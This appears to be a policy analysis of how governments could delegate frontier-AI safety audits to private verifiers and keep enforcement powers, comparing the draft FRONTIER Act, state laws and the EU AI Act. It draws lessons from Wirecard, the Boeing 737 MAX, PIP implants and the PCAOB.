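Under mutual recognition, two countries accept each other's approvals without repeating the checks. The United States and China are far from such an arrangement. They agreed in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported. In September they agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and planned further talks for November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

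Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the United States and China "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). This was a smaller point, but the most relevant development for delegation. If both countries' testers used similar methods, each country could at least understand the other's results, though accepting them would be a much larger step.

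Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on minimum guardrails but gave no details. The Chinese account described in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* mentions only greater cooperation on AI, and the meeting produced no major breakthrough. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

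Experts who spoke to VOA expected the dialogue to produce, at most, a system for notifying each other of incidents. Even that would depend on national oversight. One of the experts, technology policy consultant Paul Triolo, said that both governments would first need to require their own large AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which were serious enough to pass on. The United States still has no federal law requiring such reports. California's developers report to the state, so Washington might learn of an incident too late to warn Beijing.

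The World Internet Conference report suggests that many other countries have the same weakness. It assessed 24 countries on 22 measures, using public information up to August 31, 2026:

| Measure | Countries with fairly stable arrangements, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Taking part in international bodies and sharing test methods | 14 |
| Notifying other countries of risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises | 7 |
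| Mutual recognition of certificates, dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement | Fewer than 30%, so at most 7 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 |
| Reducing risks and controlling deployment | 5 |

Countries have thus found it easier to join international bodies than to build the working systems those bodies would rely on. The figures are only a rough guide, because the measure for mutual recognition combines it with two other things, and public documents may describe a system that hardly functions. The report's writers say it is not a ranking. Employees of Chinese AI companies contributed to it, and its other co-leader, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, also co-wrote the 2023 certification proposal.

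China's government prefers a central role for the UN, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, while the US has so far dealt with China directly. Even without settling that disagreement, the two governments could start by exchanging test questions on, say, biological weapons, running them on their own developers' models and sharing the scores. Neither would have to trust the other's scores at first. Many Chinese models have publicly available weights, so American testers could repeat the tests and check whether the Chinese regulator had reported accurately. Chinese testers would have a harder time checking American results, because most leading American models are available only through their developers' services.

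## Enforcement powers kept against the developer

Test results and auditors' reports can only alert officials to a possible problem. The delegating authority needs its own powers to make a developer fix it, because a private auditor can't fine its client and a state regulator may be unwilling to act. The authority must be able to demand information, inspect the developer directly, order it to correct a fault, fine it, and restrict or stop a model. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would give the federal government strong versions of some of these powers and omit others. The European Commission has held a fuller set since August 2026.

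### When a case should leave the delegate

A delegate can settle most faults with the developer. The terms of the delegation should specify in advance which events bring in the authority, because a delegate that wants to stay on good terms with the developer may keep holding meetings with it instead of involving the authority.

| Event | When the case should move | What the FRONTIER Act provides for a very large developer |
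|---|---|---|
| Refused access | After about five working days | The IVO may refer the refusal to the US Attorney General, and must describe any material limit on access in its report |
| Uncorrected fault | When a deadline passes and a repeated test still fails | The Under Secretary may order an extra assessment, but the bill sets no deadline for the repair |
| Serious incident | At once | The developer must report it within 72 hours, and the Under Secretary must review the report |
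| Disputed finding | When the developer rejects a finding in writing | The Under Secretary gets the IVO's report and its opinion of the developer's response, but nobody has to resolve the dispute |

Disputed findings are the hardest to handle. The Under Secretary could order another assessment to reproduce a test result, but repeating the test would not show whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The bill should name an official who must decide that by a set deadline.

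Employees may know about a violation before any auditor does. ARI's *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure* criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. This slightly overstates the gap, since any member of the public could confidentially report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary. But an engineer who saw a colleague falsify a test log could not use that channel unless the falsification led to an incident. Illinois's SB 315 protects employees who disclose violations and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting process, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

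Germany's former system for checking company accounts shows the danger of letting a regulator step in only under narrow conditions. From 2005, a private panel examined listed companies' accounts first. The state regulator, BaFin, could take over if a company refused to cooperate or disputed the result, or if BaFin seriously doubted the panel's work. In February 2019, after press reports of fraud at the payments company Wirecard, BaFin asked the panel to examine its accounts. The panel had about 15 staff and gave the job mainly to one person. The examination was still unfinished when Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 with €1.9 billion missing. BaFin maintained that it had lacked the power to run its own examination in the meantime. Germany then scrapped the arrangement, and BaFin has examined accounts itself since 2022.

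Wirecard had not openly refused access, and there was no finding to dispute, so a delegate's slowness should also be a trigger for the authority to step in. Better still, the authority should be able to do so without proving that a trigger has occurred, as the European Central Bank can with a small bank.

### What officials could find out for themselves

Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the Under Secretary would receive the IVO's reports, and officials could ask for the materials supporting them. Large developers would also have to send in a summary of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

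The bill gives the Under Secretary no express power to enter a developer's offices, question an engineer or run a test on a model. An official who suspected that an IVO had missed something would have to order another assessment. The wording seems to allow a different IVO to do it, which would help, but the official would still be relying on someone else's account. The Under Secretary couldn't order another assessment for developers below the "very large" tier, because section 5 doesn't apply to them. The Justice Department could obtain more records after suing a developer, but it would need grounds to sue.

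Congress could fix this by giving the Under Secretary's staff the same access as an IVO, to developers in both tiers. Even if the staff used this access only once or twice a year, a developer that knew they could visit would have less reason to be selective about what it showed its IVO.

### Fines and the order of lawsuits

A developer that violated section 4, which covers frameworks, compliance audits and incident reports, could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. The same maximum would apply to most of a very large developer's duties under section 5. Failing to register would cost a flat $10,000 a day. The US Attorney General would have to sue for any of these penalties; the Under Secretary could not impose them. The Attorney General could also ask the court for an injunction ordering the developer to comply with the Act.

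Neither section expressly fines a developer for inadequate safeguards, but the Under Secretary could address some of these inadequacies indirectly by setting specific minimum requirements for frameworks. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes conformity with those requirements as part of the section 4 duty, so a developer whose framework fell short could be in violation. The bill's text doesn't make that link as clearly as the summary does, but it should.

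State attorneys general who opt in could bring the same suits, but the federal government would take priority. Suppose California sues a developer in March for refusing to give its IVO access. California would normally have to notify the US Attorney General before suing, and the US Attorney General could then join the case. If the US Attorney General filed a separate suit over the same refusal in June, the court would have to pause California's case. California could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. If the US Attorney General had sued first, California could not have sued over that refusal while the federal case was pending.

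This rule spares developers from defending two cases about the same conduct. It also lets an Attorney General who wants to protect a developer file a suit, freeze California's suit, and settle for very little. California would then have to argue that the settlement wasn't a binding resolution. To prevent this, Congress could let the state object to a settlement before the court approves it. Trahan's November revision may change these provisions, but its full text was not out when Broadband Breakfast covered it on November 29.

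### Emergency orders

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power covers every developer that has trained or begun training a model above the computing threshold, whatever its revenue, so it would apply to the research venture that the audit requirements don't cover. An order could be narrow, such as one that blocks a model's answers on biology or bars its use without a particular safeguard.

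The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. If a weak filter lets anyone obtain help with a biological weapon today, the risk is arguably present even if nobody is planning an attack. A developer would reply that "imminent" must mean the harm itself is close, since otherwise the word adds almost nothing. Congress should choose between these readings, because the broad one would let the Secretary act on many unfavorable IVO reports and the narrow one on very few.

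The procedure has five main steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and serves a provisional order, which takes effect immediately. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too close to allow it.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
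3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner.
4. Before it lapses, the Secretary may replace it with a final order based on a written finding. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.
5. The developer may challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it.

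The timetable is tight for the government. If the developer waits until day 10 to request a hearing, the Secretary's decision may not come until day 40, which leaves five days to issue a final order before the provisional order lapses. A final order requires a provisional order in force, and a second provisional order would need materially different facts. A late decision could therefore leave a dangerous model running with no way to stop it on the original evidence.

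It is harsh on developers too. Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final order replaced it, so the Secretary could stop a model for up to 45 days on a weak case without ever issuing a final order. Early review by a judge, perhaps within two weeks, would protect developers without delaying the provisional order.

A person who breached an order could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and up to 10 years in prison if the violation was willful. An order would also normally cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid the order by fine-tuning the model and renaming it.

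The larger gap is that the bill sets no deadline for the Secretary to answer an IVO's referral of an imminent risk and doesn't require reasons for declining to act. Congress would get a copy of each order within three days, but no notice of a refusal. Donald Trump sees the AI industry as an engine of the stock market, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and a Secretary who serves him might well prefer to wait. The Secretary should have to answer each referral in writing within three days and send Congress a copy.

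The rival AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill covers only systems offered to third parties and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack would probably not have qualified, because it began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

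The two bills would also conflict. Under the FRONTIER Act, no other law could authorize a federal agency to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk unless that law expressly referred to the Act's emergency section. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, a developer that received a shutdown order from Homeland Security could argue that the order was unenforceable, and the model would still be running while a court decided.

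### The Commission's powers

Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the EU AI Act set out the European Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose AI models.

| Power | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Required reports, and an IVO's report and supporting materials | Any further information needed to assess compliance (Article 91) |
| Inspect | No direct power, but the Under Secretary may order an assessment of a very large developer | Evaluate the model, including through source code (Article 92) |
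| Order corrections | A court may order compliance with the Act | Request compliance or measures against a systemic risk (Article 93) |
| Fine | A court may impose up to $1 million per violation per day | The Commission may impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101) |
| Restrict or stop a model | The Secretary may do so for an imminent catastrophic risk | Request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93) |

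The Commission makes requests under Article 93, but Article 101 lets it fine a provider that ignores one. It can therefore demand a better filter after an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, without showing that a catastrophe is imminent. The power to make such a demand at this stage is the main one missing from the American bill. The Commission can also accept a provider's promise to reduce a systemic risk and make that promise binding.

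The Commission's powers also have limits. It can fine a provider only for acting intentionally or negligently, and it must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These articles also don't expressly allow the Commission to search a provider's offices, a power it has over the largest online platforms under the Digital Services Act. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the AI Act.

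### State penalties and the record so far

The state penalties are much smaller. California's SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York's legislature originally passed maximums of $10 million and $30 million, along with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, but lawmakers agreed to drop the ban and cut the fines so that the governor would sign. In all three states, only the attorney general can bring a case, and none of the laws includes a power to stop a model.

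These powers have hardly been used. The Commission does not appear to have announced a fine or restriction under the new articles by early December 2026, four months after they became usable. The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until January 2027. The federal powers exist only in a bill, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists as pending in committee.

California has had the longest opportunity to use these powers. In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI answered that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that it didn't believe this model could. The state does not appear to have sued. A compliance auditor might have settled within a few weeks whether the safeguards were required, or at least told the attorney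 general whether the accusation was worth pursuing, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to have an auditor.

### A 30-day violation at a $50 billion company

The table shows the most a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion could pay for violating one duty for 30 days. It counts the state violation once.

| Penalty | Maximum | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 0.002% |
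| FRONTIER Act, ordinary violation | $30 million | 0.06% |
| AI Kill Switch Act, ordinary violation | $60 million | 0.12% |
| FRONTIER Act, breach of an emergency order | $300 million | 0.6% |
| AI Kill Switch Act, breach of an emergency order | $600 million | 1.2% |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | 3% |

The company takes in $30 million in revenue in a little over five hours. If it had skipped a safety test to release a model 30 days early, and that model brought in a tenth of the company's revenue, the early release would be worth about $410 million in sales. Even a guaranteed fine of $30 million would not deter a company that cared only about money. With the EU's maximum fine, a 27% chance of being caught and fined in full would make the expected fine equal to the extra sales.

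The comparison exaggerates the difference in practice. Revenue isn't profit, and some of those sales would have come anyway, a month later. European authorities also rarely impose the maximum fine. Meta's record €1.2 billion fine under the GDPR was about 1% of its annual revenue, when the law allowed 4%. A fine at the same fraction of the AI Act's ceiling would be about $375 million, slightly less than the gain. In the US, one bad decision could breach several duties at once, and the daily count would continue until the developer complied.

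Daily fines therefore work best against a continuing refusal, such as locking an IVO out of a building, because the developer can stop the fines by letting the IVO in. They are much weaker against a past act. A developer could argue that releasing a model without a test was a single violation on a single day, for which the maximum fine is $1 million.

A suspension may deter a large company more than any of these fines. Losing the same model for 45 days would cost it about $600 million in sales, and customers might move to a rival for good. But the threat works only if officials are willing to carry it out, and they are unlikely to shut down a popular model over a late report. The bill needs a penalty in between, such as a fine of up to 1% of revenue for failing to correct a serious fault by a deadline.

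A percentage would also be fairer to smaller companies. A developer can fall under section 4 with only $50 million in revenue over three years, and a $30 million fine could bankrupt it if its investors didn't cover the fine.

### Staff who can judge a report

Officials also have to know when to use these powers, and an authority that delegates all its technical work may gradually lose the ability to judge that. Officials who never test a model themselves will struggle to tell a serious finding from a trivial one. They may trust a report that deserves suspicion, or panic over a result an expert would recognize as normal. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that "as the models are getting more powerful, it's harder to conduct oversight of them."

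The FRONTIER Act barely creates the office that would carry it out. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security appears in one line of the definitions, which has the Commerce Secretary appoint this official. Other under secretaries at the department need a presidential nomination and a Senate vote. The bill authorizes no budget or special hiring, and its only fee pays for the register of developers. Yet the new office would have to issue all its main regulations and set up a confidential system for incident reports within 180 days.

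The June draft gave most of this work to CAISI, with dedicated funding and permission to pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention CAISI. Congress could still fund the new office separately, and the sponsors may add the missing provisions. Without special pay rules, though, most of the office's specialists would earn less than $200,000 a year, while frontier developers pay experienced researchers several times that.

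An office without experts would be especially weak in an emergency. The Secretary would have to defend an order at a hearing, probably relying on the IVO that had raised the alarm. The developer's researchers would know the model better than anyone on the government's side. The bill requires a technical assessment before a final order only if the Secretary has published methods for one, so an office that never developed any could issue a final order without one, but would probably have a weaker case.

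The authority doesn't need enough people to repeat everything its delegates do. If four specialists spent two months a year testing each of ten developers' models, they would do 80 person-months of work, equal to about seven full-time jobs. A team of 20 could do this and still have people on call for incidents and license applications. At $300,000 each, including overheads, the team would cost $6 million a year. Its members should do some of the testing themselves, since reading reports alone would not keep their skills current.

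### Relying on a clean audit

A favorable report can make later enforcement awkward. A developer accused of a violation will point out that its auditor found substantial compliance, and that officials had the report for months without objecting. An official who takes action must also explain why nobody acted earlier. Wirecard's auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for about a decade, which made the allegations against the company easier to dismiss. In April 2019, Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, filed a criminal complaint against journalists who had reported the allegations.

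The FRONTIER Act neither makes a clean audit a defense nor bars a developer from using it as one. Under general American law, the developer would probably struggle to bind the government to its auditor's opinion. In *Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government could recover an overpayment from a health-care provider even though the provider had followed mistaken advice from Travelers, the private insurer that handled its Medicare claims for the government. An IVO chosen by the developer would have an even weaker claim to speak for the government.

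The audit could still help the developer in other ways. The bill forbids knowingly false statements in a transparency report but excuses those made reasonably and in good faith, and a clean audit would be good evidence of both. A court could also set a lower fine because of the audit, since $1 million a day is only the maximum. In Europe, a provider could use a favorable outside review to argue that it had not been negligent. These uses are reasonable if the developer gave the auditor everything relevant, but a developer that hid a failed test should get no credit for the audit.

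Congress could specify that a favorable audit report does not limit the government's power to investigate, order corrections or stop a model. The law could let the report reduce a fine only if the developer had disclosed all the relevant facts to the auditor and had not changed the model in a way that made the finding out of date.

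## Checking the delegate and withdrawing the delegation

A favorable audit report may be unreliable because the auditor cut corners or changed a result to please the client. The authority therefore has to check its auditors and be able to dismiss one that fails. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would give federal officials fairly good tools for finding a bad IVO, while California has given its officials very few. Neither text provides for the clients of an IVO that loses its status. Experience in other industries suggests that regulators often keep a delegate they no longer trust because they have no replacement.

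### How a bad audit comes to light

Suppose an IVO's testers get a fifth of their dangerous requests past a developer's biological weapons filter. The lead partner doesn't want to lose the client, so the report repeats the developer's claim that the filter blocks 97%. An official who read the report would see nothing wrong.

The most direct way to catch this is a back-check, in which a second team with the same access repeats the test. Section 5(h) of the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. The Under Secretary could send the order to the developer, which must then obtain an assessment, or directly to a licensed IVO. Sending it to an IVO is better because the developer could otherwise choose its own checker. The bill sets no minimum number of back-checks, so an official could avoid learning about problems by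 never ordering one.

A back-check also requires the model version that the first team tested, and the developer may no longer be running it, as METR found at OpenAI. Regulations should make developers keep each assessed version in working order for at least a few months.

Inspecting the audit files takes less work. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the IVO and the developer must each keep the unredacted report and its supporting materials for five years, and show them to the Under Secretary on request. If the partner kept the testers' raw results, an inspector could find the discrepancy in an afternoon. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to record their procedures, evidence, criteria and reasoning in enough detail for another auditor to reproduce the work. A file without raw results would then be suspicious in itself. But inspecting files is a poor way to catch lazy testing,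 because an auditor who tried only easy attacks can still have a complete file.

The testers know what they found, so one of them might report the partner. The bill neither protects IVO staff who do this nor gives them a channel for it, and it lets developers impose confidentiality requirements on IVOs. Congress should state that no confidentiality agreement prevents an IVO's employee from talking to the Under Secretary.

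If all of these checks fail, the authority may learn of the problem from an incident. Officials should then compare the incident report with the IVO's latest assessment of that developer. If the assessment missed the weakness, the files may show whether the IVO ignored evidence or whether no competent assessor could have foreseen the problem.

California's officials would have much less information for checking an IVO. Under the chaptered text of SB 813 on GovBuddy, each IVO sends the Government Operations Agency and the Legislature a yearly report, starting no sooner than a year after its designation. The report summarizes the IVO's standards and methods, and describes any changes to its application or to its governance and funding that affect its independence. It doesn't have to list the IVO's audits or their results. SB 813 also gives the Agency no express right to read audit files or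 repeat a test, so the Agency would depend mostly on complaints and newspapers.

### The odds of catching a false report

Suppose the authority repeats a randomly chosen share r of all reports, and a repeat exposes a false report with probability d. Each false report then has a chance rd of discovery. The probability that the authority catches an auditor who falsifies k reports is

1 − (1 − rd)^k

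| Share repeated (r) | Chance that a repeat exposes a false report (d) | Caught after 2 false reports | Caught after 10 false reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 19% | 65% |
| 50% | 50% | 44% | 94% |
| 50% | 80% | 64% | 99% |
| 100% | 50% | 75% | 99.9% |
| 100% | 80% | 96% | Over 99.9% |

Repeating a fifth of the reports would work fairly well in an industry like Gujarat's, where an auditor who routinely lies soon produces ten false reports. But if ten frontier AI developers each had two reports a year, an IVO that lied for one client would falsify only two of the 20. At the rates in the first row, the authority would need more than three years to have an even chance of catching it, and by then the models in the early reports would be long out of date. A small market therefore needs much heavier checking, probably of at least half the reports.

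The table also shows that checking more reports isn't enough if the checks are weak. An authority that checked every report with d at 50% would still miss a quarter of the auditors who lied twice. The value of d would be high for false claims that a test took place and much lower for false claims that a safeguard is adequate. If both teams hire the same specialist, they may miss the same problems, and d could be close to zero. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. That would give officials some idea of how much a disagreement means.

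The formula assumes that the auditor can't tell which reports the authority will repeat. Between 2015 and 2017, the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that its American regulator planned to inspect, from current and recently departed employees of the regulator. KPMG staff then improved the files for some of those audits. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An IVO would also be tempted to find out which reports will be checked, and in a field this small it would probably know someone who works for the regulator.

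Detection deters an auditor only if a penalty follows. In the earlier example, a harsh report cost an IVO $10 million in expected fees, so a falsely favorable one saves it that much. Suppose the IVO has three such clients, so that its license is worth $150 million in fees over five years. If each false report has a 10% chance of discovery and officials always revoke the license when they discover one, a false report costs the IVO $15 million on average, more than the $10 million it saves. If officials revoke the license in only half of those cases, the average cost falls to $7.5 million, and the IVO makes money by lying.

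### Grounds for withdrawal in the two texts

SB 813 requires the Agency to write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and lists six matters that those procedures must take into account. Section 3(c)(2)(C) of the FRONTIER Act also lists six grounds.

| Problem | SB 813 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty | Material misrepresentation in the application, audit reports or disclosures | A materially misleading or inaccurate plan |
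| Poor work | Failure to follow appropriate standards; inadequate documentation | Departure from its plan that materially impairs its work; failure to meet its duties under section 5 |
| Lost independence | Conflicts of interest that impair independence | A material change that compromises independence from the AI industry |
| Doubtful competence | Conduct that calls its integrity, objectivity or competence into question | Methods that new technology has made obsolete |
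| Poor security | Lapses in cybersecurity | Not listed separately |
| Unsafe models | Not listed | Verified models that fail to achieve acceptable risk mitigation, with an exception |

The main difference is how much choice officials have. California's Agency may weigh the seriousness of a lapse and suspend the IVO temporarily. The federal text lists findings that "require" the Under Secretary to revoke the license, and the one about section 5 has no threshold of seriousness. Read literally, it would require revoking the license of an IVO that sent a supplemental report on the eighth day instead of the seventh. Officials would hardly want that, so they would avoid making the finding and might get used to overlooking larger failures too.

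The federal bill also has no penalty for IVOs smaller than loss of license. It forbids an IVO to knowingly misstate or omit anything material, but its fines apply only to developers, although general laws against lying to the government could still apply to an IVO. The Under Secretary could add lesser measures, because the licensing regulations must cover the circumstances that call for "corrective action or loss of license". The regulations could, for example, require an IVO to replace a lead partner or redo an assessment at its own expense.

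Under general federal law, an IVO would normally get notice and a chance to correct the problem before losing its license, unless it had acted willfully or public safety required faster action. Expert panels could advise the Under Secretary on revocation, as they could on licensing.

In California, losing the designation might matter little to an auditor. Hiring an IVO is voluntary, and ending a designation would not by itself remove the auditor from the state's separate register. The auditor could presumably keep most of its work if its clients didn't mind the loss.

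### When a verified model proves unsafe

The most original ground for revocation on the federal list concerns unsafe models. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if models it had verified failed to achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation. To keep the license, the IVO would have to show that it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the failure happened because the developer didn't carry out the remedy, not because of any deficiency in the IVO's own work.

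Fathom praises the bill for letting the government revoke a license when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". The rule encourages verifiers to disclose known faults. The partner who hid the testers' results would have no defense if somebody later used the weak filter to build a weapon, whereas reporting them would have provided one. A partner could also cite the rule to explain to an angry client why the report can't be softer.

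But an IVO can't know in advance which weakness will matter, so its safest report would list every imaginable weakness, with a remedy for each. An official who received 200 findings would struggle to pick out the three that mattered. American banks and other financial firms already over-report in this way. They can face heavy penalties for failing to report suspicious transactions, and they filed about 4.6 million such reports in the 2023 fiscal year, far more than investigators could follow up.

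The exception also doesn't cover faults that no competent assessor could have found. People keep inventing new ways around safeguards, so a careful IVO could lose its license through bad luck. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who face liability out of proportion to their fees may refuse the highest-risk systems, where independent assessment is most valuable. The risk of losing a license despite careful work could have the same effect.

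The rule also doesn't require that anyone has come to harm. A model fails the bill's test if its catastrophic risk outweighs its benefits. A second IVO might weigh the two differently, and if the Under Secretary preferred its judgment, the first would have to lose its license even if it had made no factual errors. An IVO might respond by never giving a clearly favorable verdict. It could then argue that it hadn't "verified" the model, since the bill doesn't define the word.

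So the rule would probably make IVOs candid about the faults they know of and over-cautious about everything else. Congress could reduce this over-caution by basing the rule on whether a competent assessor, using the methods available at the time, would have found the fault. Regulations could also require each IVO to rank its findings by seriousness. A fault that the IVO ranked 150th, below many trivial ones, should not count as reported.

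### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let manufacturers' employees do certification work on its behalf since it was created in 1958. Under a program it adopted in 2005, a company such as Boeing maintains a unit of its own staff who represent the FAA. This arrangement is much closer to self-certification than using an IVO would be, but the FAA retains strong powers over its delegates. According to *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021), the FAA can rescind a delegation at any time for any appropriate reason and can reverse a delegate's decision.

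These powers were of little use while the FAA didn't understand what Boeing was doing. In March 2016, Boeing changed the design of MCAS, software that could automatically push down the nose of its new 737 MAX. That September, the FAA delegated certification of the flight control computer, including the logic of MCAS, to Boeing. The plane entered service in 2017. Bad data from a single sensor triggered the software on two flights, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. The FAA didn't receive full details of how MCAS worked until January 2019, between the two crashes.

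In a 2016 survey by Boeing, nearly 40% of the delegated unit's members who responded said they had encountered what they perceived as undue pressure. Yet seven internal audits by the unit in 2018 and 2019 found no violation of the FAA's rules on undue pressure, though one noted that staff lacked confidence in the process for reporting it. A confidential survey of every IVO's staff would be cheap, and an authority could learn more from it than from the IVO's own account of its procedures.

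The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. A compliance audit could therefore have approved the work. The inspector general also found that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure adequate independence, and that FAA engineers struggled to combine certification with oversight. The FAA office that mainly oversaw Boeing had only about 40 staff in 2021, by Elias's count.

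Congress responded in December 2020 with the U.S. Congress' *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*. Elias describes its main changes to delegation:

- The FAA approves or rejects each person whom a manufacturer nominates to its unit.
- Managers at makers of large passenger planes may not interfere with the unit's members, for example by threatening them or giving them conflicting work.
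- The FAA assigns its own safety advisers to the units at the large manufacturers, and audits each unit at least every seven years.
- A maker of large passenger planes that hides safety-critical information about a design can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.
- The FAA may not delegate certain safety assessments until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will react.

The Act also repealed targets from 2018 that had pushed the FAA to delegate as fully as possible, and it authorized $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep technical experts.

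The FAA took back only one delegated task from Boeing, issuing airworthiness certificates for finished planes. It did this for the 737 MAX in 2019 and, because of production problems, for the 787 in 2022. An airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual plane matches the approved design and is safe to fly. This was the right task to take back for the 787, but the MAX's fatal error was in the design itself, so even a perfect inspection of each finished plane would not have revealed it.

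Doing the work directly didn't guarantee good results either. By January 2024, the FAA had been issuing every MAX's certificate itself for more than four years. That month, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, and the FAA capped MAX production at 38 planes a month, according to Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787* (2026). The bolts that should have held the panel were missing, and an inspector looking at the finished cabin could not have seen that.

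The FAA returned the task more carefully than it had withdrawn it. From September 29, 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some planes in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). Over the next eight months, the FAA saw "comparable production quality findings" in both sets of weeks. It gave the whole task back on July 20, 2026 (FAA, 2026). Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results, so its unit may have been more careful than usual. Even so, the method is good for an IVO returning from suspension. A government team could write one six-monthly assessment and the IVO the next, until officials had enough of both to compare.

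### Breast implants and European notified bodies

In the EU, private organizations called notified bodies assess the riskier medical devices before manufacturers can sell them. National authorities designate these bodies, and the manufacturer chooses and pays one. This arrangement is closer to section 5 of the FRONTIER Act than the FAA's is.

The German notified body TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. Between 1998 and 2008 it visited PIP's premises eight times and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested. For much of that time PIP was filling most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone, and its staff hid the evidence when the auditors came. French officials discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By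 then some 300,000 to 400,000 women worldwide had PIP implants.

PIP deliberately deceived its auditor, TÜV Rheinland, and courts have disagreed about whether the auditor was liable. But TÜV Rheinland might have discovered the fraud years earlier if it had seen PIP's invoices for industrial silicone or had one implant tested in a laboratory. AI auditors should likewise examine what the developer actually runs. An IVO that tests only the model the developer hands it, on a date agreed months before, could be deceived in much the same way as TÜV Rheinland was.

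The EU tightened the checks on both manufacturers and notified bodies. From 2013, it expected notified bodies to make unannounced visits to manufacturers, normally at least once every three years, and to test samples. The same year, national authorities began assessing notified bodies jointly with experts from the European Commission and other countries, so an authority that had been too lenient with its own notified bodies no longer assessed them alone. A 2017 regulation made these joint assessments compulsory, required every notified body to apply again for designation, and required national authorities to review samples of the notified bodies' files.

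The tougher checks cut the number of notified bodies from around 80 to fewer than 60 within about five years, as some lost their designation or gave up part of their work. When the 2017 regulation began to apply in May 2021, only about 20 had qualified under it. Manufacturers could not get appointments, and hospitals feared shortages of essential devices. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to 2027 and 2028, which left many devices on the market with certificates issued under the older, weaker rules.

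TÜV Rheinland kept its designation after the scandal and also qualified under the new regulation. The reforms probably improved its work and that of its competitors. But they show that an authority that raises standards faster than auditors can meet them may end up relying on the old approvals for longer.

### Inspections of accounting firms after Enron

Before 2002, American accounting firms mostly reviewed one another's work. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after years of misleading accounts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. In July 2002, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to set standards for the auditors of public companies, inspect their work and punish failures. Every year it inspects the firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least every three years.

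PCAOB inspectors choose audits, read the files and question the audit firm's staff. They record a serious deficiency if the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion. In 2024 they found such deficiencies in 39% of the audits they reviewed, down from 46% in 2023. At the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%.

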